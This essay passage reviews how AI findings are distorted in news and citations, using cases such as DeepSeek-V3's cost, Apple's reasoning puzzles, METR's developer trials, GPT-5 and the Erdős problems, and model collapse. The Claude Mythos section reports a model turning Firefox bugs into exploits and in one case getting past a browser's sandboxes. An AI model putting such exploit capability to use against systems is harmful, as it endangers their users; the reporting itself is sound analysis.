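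ASIS International, an association of security professionals, made the chatbots look better than they were. It compared the 51% of answers with significant issues in an earlier BBC study with "only 37 percent" in the EBU study. But the 37% covers only the answers that the BBC rated, which the EBU used for comparison with the earlier study. The figure for all broadcasters is 45%. The improvement at the BBC may be real, especially since the earlier study used paid versions of some assistants, but readers of the ASIS account would take 37% as the overall figure.

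The date of the tests also mattered, because ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the report came out in October 2025. In April 2026, *EBU and BBC study finds AI assistants often misreport news* (Çıtak, 2026) still called the study "new research". In July 2026, more than a year after the tests, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% figure. It gave the month of the report but did not identify the models the broadcasters had tested.

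Newer tests exist, but none repeats the EBU's method. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of the questions and calls the results mixed. The chatbots were accurate on many questions, but they sometimes gave outdated information or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. These results don't show what the EBU's 45% figure would be today.

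Retellings can also exaggerate good news about AI. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The headline of Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, has "beat" in place of "may be better", although 30 questions are weak evidence for the stronger claim.

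### What is different about news on AI?

Sumner and colleagues could check a press release against a peer-reviewed paper. That is often impossible with AI, because companies announce their own test results when they release a model, and the announcement may be the only account. In that case, the same company built the system, chose and ran the tests, and wrote the publicity. Journalists can still try the model themselves or ask outsiders to comment, but they have no independent write-up.

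Critics of AI can also have a conflict of interest. The EBU's members compete with chatbots for readers, and they designed the questions, rated the answers and publicised the result. DW, the German international broadcaster, took part in the study and then covered it as news. This conflict is a reason to read beyond the headline but not to dismiss the report, which describes its methods in enough detail for readers to spot the effect of Gemini's missing links.

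AI researchers also tend to post papers as preprints, before peer review, so the first coverage may describe a version that the authors later revise. This happened with PulseAugur's summary of the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, though a single case doesn't show how often coverage comes too early.

There is better evidence that news about AI follows the industry. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. He also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story. Most of this research predates the boom in coverage of generative AI. An article prompted by a product launch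 can be critical of the product, so these counts are better evidence of who sets the agenda than of how accurate the coverage is.

Marisa Porto, a journalism professor interviewed for Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, says AI coverage lacks follow-up on whether products worked and whether people adopted them. She blames the speed of releases and the economics of news. This is one expert's impression, but it fits the other evidence. Without follow-up, inflated launch claims and outdated reports of failure both stay uncorrected.

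Researchers and developers contribute to AI hype too, according to *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), which defines it as claims about AI systems without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition would also cover an unsupported claim that AI *can't* do something, although the paper is mainly about inflated promises.

Researchers often promote their own papers on social media. *A Vision for Auto Research with LLM Agents* (2025) reports, from preliminary tests, that posts on X of under 280 characters got about 30% more engagement than longer ones about the same papers. On the blogging site Medium, detailed posts kept readers' attention better than short summaries. A short post has little room for the model version, the settings and the date, which may be part of why tweets generalise so much. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports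 that researchers increasingly let language models draft such posts. It calls this kind of promotion "a distinct trust problem" and recommends that authors remain responsible for the facts, but it does not measure how often the posts are wrong.

### Is coverage of AI too positive or too negative?

Many computer scientists complain to Nielsen about relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots", but the studies he cites mostly find the press too friendly. Both may be right about different places and times. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news stresses caution about AI more than news elsewhere does, largely because its coverage is more negative in general. By contrast, a 2024 study described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found steady optimism, national pride and almost no mention of risks in Chinese state-aligned media.

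However, a story's tone is a poor guide to whether it overclaims or underclaims. A negative article warning that AI will soon take most people's jobs may greatly overstate what AI has been shown to do. A reassuring article saying that chatbots will never replace doctors may understate AI's abilities because it relies on a test of an old model. Researchers can only tell which way a story errs by comparing its claims with the finding, as Sumner and colleagues did for health but the studies of tone did not.

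## How did some well-known AI findings change in the retelling?

The original numbers and wording of five well-known AI findings from 2024 to 2026 are public, so anyone can compare them with the retellings. Famous cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often findings get distorted, but they do show which conditions were left out and where. In four of the five, a second, opposite distortion soon appeared.

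### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a downloadable language model that performed about as well as leading closed models on many benchmarks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million.

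In the next sentence, DeepSeek restricts the figure to the "official training" of V3. The figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change one part of a design to see what it contributes. It also excludes salaries, because it is just hours multiplied by a price. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a DeepSeek model in the R1 series, and the cost table doesn't include that model's training.

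Later reviews repeated the number without the exclusion. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, compares $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Readers of either passage can't tell whether the two figures cover the same costs. The second review also gives the figure for V3-0324, an update that DeepSeek released in March 2025, three months after the report it came from.

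The abstract of DeepSeek's report may have contributed to this misreading. It gives the hours for the model's "full training" but not the dollar cost. "Full" here refers to all three stages of training, but a reader could easily take it to mean everything it cost to create the model.

The number looks sound for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate the computing needed for a model of V3's size and training data, and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU hours. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison than the reviews do because it compares hours with hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, about 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges that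 some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but the independent estimate makes it less likely that DeepSeek greatly understated the hours. There is thus decent evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 with unusually little computing, but its report contains no evidence that a company starting from nothing could develop such a model for $5.6 million.

An automated fact-checker made a different mistake about the same figure. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a system for testing AI research assistants, includes an example in which a language model checks the statement that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" GPU hours. The model correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high. But it also said the dollar figure was a community estimate that the V3 paper does not report, when the figure is in a table in that paper's introduction. The model cited only one sentence from the abstract and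 a Medium post, so it had probably not used the rest of the paper. The final review upheld the model's verdict because the hours were wrong, and didn't mention its mistake about the dollar figure.

DeepSeek had nothing to correct, because it stated in its original report that its cost figure for V3 excluded research. But the report doesn't give the cost of that research, so nobody can work out from it what V3 cost to develop.

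### Apple's puzzles and the joke rebuttal

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. The models had to list every move themselves, without tools such as a program to compute the list.

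The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, and on the Tower of Hanoi this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less, although they were far from their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

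VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted a social media post that said Apple had "just proved" that models such as Claude and DeepSeek-R1 "don't actually reason at all". The post didn't mention the puzzles or the middle range of difficulty, where reasoning had helped. VentureBeat itself wrote that, according to Apple's researchers, such models were not a viable path to human-level AI. Shojaee and colleagues conclude only that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers", and describe their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

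Apple's researchers share some of the responsibility for how their paper was retold. Its title, "The Illusion of Thinking", invites the stronger reading, and the limitations come at the end. In the first version, they wrote that accuracy was "collapsing to zero", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025). They later softened this to "near-zero". They also gave no human baseline, as VentureBeat's reporter pointed out. A baseline would have helped because many people would probably lose their place in a list of 255 moves too.

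Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and the paper at first listed it as lead author under the name "C. Opus". VentureBeat presented the paper as a serious rebuttal. RCR Wireless headlined its story *Anthropic fires back* because the reporter had taken the model's affiliation to mean that Anthropic was the author, and the site later added a correction.

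Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke. He later wrote that his "obvious satire" had turned out to be indistinguishable from papers people submit in earnest (Kellogg, 2025, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*). The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the paper was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, objected that AI enthusiasts were still passing it around as a refutation.

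Although it was written as a joke, the paper made a good argument. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures. They have since removed those cases, but they explain the change by saying that the puzzle's "dynamics shift" at that size, which understates the fact that it becomes impossible.

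Lawsen's argument about the Tower of Hanoi is much weaker. He claimed that the models failed because the full list of moves would not fit within their output limit. His own corrected calculation allows ten tokens (word fragments) per move. At that rate, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution, but the models failed at about eight disks, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens. He then argued that the models had chosen to cut long answers short. That could explain an unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40. They also removed the cases with more than 12 disks, where the length limit was a fair objection.

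Lawsen had better results when he asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. But he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Lawrence Chan of the research organisation METR, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone would judge a model without the code tools that ordinary chatbots have. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a tool can supply the right answer without any understanding of the problem. They disagree partly about whether to test an AI product with its tools or the model unaided, so a model's failure on the unaided test doesn't settle what the product can do.

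Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the length limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which counts against Lawsen's argument. On River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and the model did far better than those in Apple's tests. It easily solved puzzles with a two-person boat, while Apple's models had mostly failed at three pairs with such a boat. It also solved a case with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, though a boat that size makes the puzzle easy with any number of pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The paper's own abstract overstates the largest case it solved, giving it as "over 100" pairs when it had exactly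 100.

The original finding supports only the narrower claim that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long Tower of Hanoi solutions without tools. Four puzzles could not prove that "AI cannot reason" even in 2025, and the phrase is a poor description of the technology in late 2026, because later models have solved major open problems in mathematics.

### METR's slower programmers

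METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

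Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The gap between belief and measurement is arguably the more durable result, because it gives reason to distrust any survey that asks programmers how much time AI saves them.

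The trial is often shortened to "AI slows programmers down", although its abstract gives the number of developers, their experience, the type of project, the dates and the models. Becker and colleagues also warned readers twice against overgeneralising. They found evidence that the slowdown came partly from how well the developers knew their projects and from the projects' size, which averaged over a million lines of code. They thought AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that future models might speed up even these developers.

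METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it published the raw results with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
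| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. A larger problem is that the experiment had begun to lose the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

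If the tasks with the largest expected savings never enter an experiment, it will underestimate the average time saved. METR therefore considers the results a likely lower bound, and believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of this increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI saved about 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected a large saving. This fits METR's explanation, since developers were holding back tasks of that kind.

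The update led to new distortions. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that some posts presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. These posts used the better of two results, which came from ten people, and left out both the interval and METR's warning. They also got the arithmetic slightly wrong, because someone who needs 18% less time gets about 22% more done per hour.

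Bowley was right to object, but his own summary overstates another point. He writes that developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. METR reported that a growing share of developers felt this way, and that the problem seemed to affect a minority of both developers and tasks.

*Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, made the opposite mistake to the posts. It said the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", but the estimate went from 19% more time to 18% less. METR's wording may have caused the error. METR measures the effect as a change in time, so a negative number means time saved, but its update describes the result as "a speedup of -18%". A reader who takes a negative speedup to be a slowdown will conclude that the estimate barely changed.

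The 2025 result still holds for the developers, projects and tools in the trial, but it's no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers generally. METR's later data can't provide a replacement figure, and METR is now redesigning the experiment.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Many are obscure, and some are so loosely worded that Bloom had to work out what Erdős probably meant (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bloom marks a problem as "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, but one may still exist in the literature, because one person can't know all of it.

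In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had "all been open for decades". Weil left out the words "listed as", which were the only sign that the problems' status came from a website.

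Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post. Bloom's reply also changed in the retelling. eWeek quotes him as calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and The Decoder as calling it "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Misrepresentation" is closer to an accusation. eWeek quotes the whole sentence, so its version is more likely to be exact.

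Bloom's correction was about ten problems, but some commentators treated it as a verdict on the technology. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". She also wrote that the model had scraped answers from the internet and presented them "as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references to other people's work. It was Weil who described the solutions as new.

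Finding ten solutions that the curator of the list had missed is useful, since a mathematician might otherwise spend months on a solved problem. It shows skill at searching the literature, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 could prove new theorems, because these problems had already been solved.

Erdős problems have since become a common measure of how good AI is at mathematics. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from them to make comparisons more rigorous, and counts 1,217 problems on Bloom's site, of which 652 remain unsolved. Later models have gone well beyond literature searches and solved major open problems. Bloom's correction of the October 2025 posts is still correct, but citing it in late 2026 to show that AI only copies existing mathematics understates what AI can do.

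### Claude Mythos and the 72% figure

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and at first gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, because the model was so good at computer security tasks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could turn known bugs in the Firefox web browser into exploits, which are programs that use a bug to make software do something it shouldn't. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

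Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model, reports the same results as percentages. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the relevant pages, gives 250 trials, five for each of 50 types of crash. The numbers agree, since 181 of 250 is 72.4%. Partial successes bring the total to 84.0%.

People repeated the claim that Mythos could turn a Firefox bug into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for its predecessor. One condition this left out was that the test environment imitated only part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally isolates web content from the rest of the computer or Firefox's other layers of defence. The 72% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model could break into a complete browser.

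The second condition is that nearly all the successful attempts relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, full successes fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, a transcription of the card's chapter on cybersecurity. Critics of the coverage focused on the lower figure with good reason. A reader who hears "72% of the time" will think the model can exploit most of the bugs it is given, when it had mainly exploited the same two repeatedly.

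Critics also stressed that the two bugs had already been fixed, but the next version, Firefox 148, had fixed all the bugs in the test. Carlini and colleagues mention this in the same sentence as the result for Opus 4.6. The exploits wouldn't work on an updated browser, but the fixes don't make the task easier unless the model had learned about the bugs in training. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that tests on known bugs generally have this weakness, and say it is one reason they turned to undiscovered bugs.

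The 4.4% figure is also misleading by itself. With the two bugs removed, Mythos Preview still had at least partial success in 85.2% of trials, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6 and 12.0% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic used the test mainly to compare its models, and the gap between them remained very large. Picking the two most useful bugs from a large set is also part of the skill, since an attacker needs only one that works. The test environment lacked some defences, but Carlini and colleagues report a separate case in which the model got past a browser's sandboxes. One case doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the model didn't need a weakened environment to succeed.

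The critics took their number from Anthropic's own document, so Anthropic had not hidden it. The company can fairly be faulted for the smaller problem of making the striking result much easier to repeat than the result that qualified it. A fair one-sentence summary is that Mythos Preview fully exploited Firefox bugs in 72% of trials without the browser's sandbox, and in 4% once Anthropic removed the two bugs it relied on most.

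Later evidence supports the broader claim that the model was a large advance in computer security. Anthropic reported that the model beat every other one tested on three further benchmarks, two of them from outside researchers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes using this and other models to find and fix an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs in Firefox. Mozilla says that only a few months earlier, AI-written bug reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop". That reputation was apparently deserved at the time, but it was badly out of date by May 2026.

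Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mozilla counted 271 fixed vulnerabilities, while the official security advisory credits Claude by name for only three entries. The two numbers may not conflict, since one advisory entry can cover several bugs. Neither number is evidence for or against the 72%, because finding a bug and exploiting it are different tasks.

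### What went missing

| Case | What the retelling lost | How it misled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's training cost | The figure covers computing for the official training only | Made developing a leading model look far cheaper than the report shows |
| Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* | Four puzzles, models from early 2025, no tools | Underclaiming; the joke rebuttal then overclaimed by blaming output limits |
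| METR's trial of developers | Experienced developers, large familiar projects, early-2025 tools | Underclaiming; posts about an "18% boost" then overclaimed |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | "Listed as" before "open" | Overclaiming; some of the reaction then underclaimed |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Firefox | No browser sandbox, and heavy reliance on two bugs | Overclaiming; the 4.4% figure alone underclaims |

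## What changes when researchers cite each other?

Researchers keep citing a result for years after news coverage of it ends, and by then the AI models tested may be long out of use. Bowman's paper on underclaiming is an early and thorough account of this problem. Its main example is a sound study that later papers cited badly.

### A 2017 result that outlived its models

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question by picking out a phrase. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For example, one paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A system correctly named him as the 38-year-old quarterback, but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after they added "Quarterback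 Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

A program wrote these sentences by altering names, numbers and adjectives in the question and attaching a false answer, and crowdworkers fixed the grammar. In the harder version of the test, the program tried up to five sentences and kept the one that lowered the score the most. In the easier version, it added one at random. The scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale up to 100. Across 16 systems, the average fell from 75 to 36 in the harder version.

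| Who answered | Original paragraphs | Most damaging sentence added | Random sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

ReasoNet had the best original score of the systems Jia and Liang tested. Unlike ReasoNet, BERT and XLNet are pretrained. Bowman took the BERT and XLNet scores from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), which cautions that results on test sets like these vary from one training run to the next. The five-point difference between BERT and XLNet may therefore be noise, but a rise from 39 to 69 is very unlikely to be.

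Later papers often cited the 2017 result without naming the systems tested. Bowman's most prominent example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, which cited Jia and Liang for the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on cases that differ from their training data. The claim was partly true, since XLNet still lost 20 points in the harder version and people lost only 13. But the systems Jia and Liang tested had about twice XLNet's error rate, so the citation made the problem look much worse than it was.

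Bowman knew of no results for newer models on this test. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later reported that DeBERTa-large, a model from 2020, scored 86.5 on the harder version and 89.1 on the easier one. The easier version's score is about level with people's, and Jia and Liang consider that version the more meaningful comparison.

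Harder distractions worked for longer. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added whole fake paragraphs to questions that require several steps of reasoning, and GPT-4's score fell 14 points when there were four. The choice of model matters as much as the year. In *Power in Numbers* (2024), a single added sentence halved the score of a small model, ELECTRA-Small, much as in 2017. Citing that result by its publication date makes an old weakness look recent.

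### Old models and borrowed arguments

Bowman also checked how old the models in new research were. He randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models at NAACL, a language-technology conference, in 2021. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which came out in autumn 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. A similar check of a conference later that year found a lag of two years. Ten papers is a very small sample, but Gringras and Salahshoor have since found a lag across thousands of papers.

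Bowman grants that there can be good reasons to study an older model. But he thinks many of these researchers could have run the same analysis on newer models with nearly the same design, and that the results might have been very different. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance while DeBERTa scored 96%. Because of the lag, a literature review will set the successes of the newest systems beside the weaknesses of older ones, which may look so severe that the successes seem hard to believe.

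Citations can also misrepresent a philosophical argument as an experimental result. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is a relation between language and the world outside it. By that definition, a translation program works without meaning even if it has a rich internal model of the world, so the argument can't be used to predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. Yet one later paper cited Bender and Koller as having found that models exploit biased patterns instead of understanding language. Another cited them to motivate a new training technique, although its model would still learn from form alone.

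Bowman takes hype just as seriously. He thinks it is probably worst in company publicity and the media, but still common in research papers. He also sees it as a cause of underclaiming, because it is rational to distrust good benchmark scores if earlier ones usually led to disappointment.

Bowman's proposed rule applies to any paper that describes a model's failure. The paper should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was meant to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately leaves out successes because developers try to reproduce them in the next generation of models. But a success can also depend on the test configuration, as Claude Mythos Preview's 72% did, and the rule wouldn't have required anyone to mention the missing browser sandbox.

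### How faithful are citations in general?

Bowman chose his examples by hand and doesn't estimate how many citations mislead. Such estimates exist for other fields. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes a check of 3,347 citing claims in leading psychology journals, which found that about 19% omitted a crucial nuance or misrepresented the source. The paper's own study automates the comparison so that it can cover all of science.

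Chen and colleagues started with about 42 million English-language papers. They kept citing sentences that end with a reference to a single source and that a classifier labelled as background. Another classifier picked out the sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions, about 30% of the total. A third model then compared the citing sentence with each of these and scored the match from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (exactly the same). The researchers used the highest score as the measure of the citation's fidelity. Most of the roughly 13 million pairs scored around 3.5, between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same".

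Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field, or papers that anyone can read for free. It was highest for medium-sized teams, and lower when the first author was more senior or the source was heavily cited. These associations are all weak: free access was associated with fidelity 0.024 points higher, a shared field with 0.029 points higher, and ten more years between source and citation with 0.07 points lower. Together, all the factors explain about 5% of the variation in fidelity.

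Computer science papers scored about 0.2 points below biology and medicine papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that computer scientists engage less closely with earlier work because their field changes so fast. The gap may also come from the measurement, because the classifier that finds results was trained on biomedical abstracts. It may miss more of the results in computer science papers, leaving fewer sentences to match.

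Taking the best match has other drawbacks. Authors cite a whole paper, so it's unclear which sentence they meant, and Chen and colleagues describe their score as an upper bound. An accurate summary of the whole paper may score poorly because it resembles no single sentence, but a citation that repeats an overstated sentence from the source can get a perfect score. For example, "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" would match the abstract of the invented study perfectly.

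The score can also be high when a claim has changed. In Chen and colleagues' example of high fidelity, the source found that music and speech during pregnancy were "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, while the citing paper said they "might prevent" autistic traits. The pair scored 4.1, although the change would count as a stronger causal claim on Sumner and colleagues' scale for health news. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score combines several kinds of difference and doesn't directly identify miscitations.

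### The telephone effect

Chen and colleagues also tested whether findings degrade as they pass from paper to paper. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same source and matched in year and field. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that cites the source. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 points lower on average for fidelity to the source.

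That is a small effect on a five-point scale. It is a little under a quarter of the standard deviation, which the regression results imply is about 0.26 points. Citing an intermediary also doesn't prove that the authors relied on it or even read it, and papers that cite one may differ in other ways from papers that don't.

Chen and colleagues also found that when the intermediary had low fidelity, the later paper tended to have low fidelity too. This is the finding they present as established in their abstract, but it is only a correlation. If a source has no sentence that states its claim clearly, every paper that cites it will get a low fidelity score, whether or not the researchers copied each other.

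Two papers on citation accuracy describe the same line of research differently. Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how misprints spread through physics bibliographies. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an estimate that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of authors did not read the full text of papers they cited. It does not mention physics or misprints, or that the figure is an estimate.

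### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

A small average effect can hide a few chains of citation that badly distort a claim. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one in full. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis and damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed it and the 675 citations between them.

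Ten of the papers had the most relevant data. Four supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The six that weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%, although nobody had refuted their data. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, but two of the six critical ones did too, so other researchers weren't simply favouring a famous group.

Review articles amplified the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of the paths, though none of them contained new data on the claim.

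Some citations misreported what the source had found. One study found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with it or its precursor in the other two. Three papers cited the study as confirmation, and within ten years those three had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

One laboratory suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this work as evidence and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage, although no one had done a new experiment. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. Of the 37 citations for the claim about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing.

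Greenberg shows that researchers were more confident than their evidence justified, but their claim could still be true. He studied only that one claim, though *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on a type of lung surgery. The bias is not always so extreme. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that papers that found harm from this chemical were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

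### Does AI-written text ruin AI models?

AI research has a similar case in model collapse, the idea that models get worse when they learn from text written by earlier models. In the best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They had the resulting model write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations.

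The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. When later generations got none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. For comparison, the model had scored 115 before any training on this text. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original text, they found "only minor degradation". Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

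Shumailov and colleagues state in their abstract that "indiscriminate use" of AI-written text causes "irreversible defects", and that the effect is ubiquitous among generative models. They leave out the size of the model they tested, that they had not trained it from scratch, and that the effect was much milder with 10% real text. In the paper itself, they write that they could easily reproduce the effect in larger models but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

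The main condition in the paper's mathematical section is that each generation learns only from the newest model's output. Even the published paper misstated this condition, setting the wrong symbol to zero in the formula. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the mistake eight months later, and the results weren't affected.

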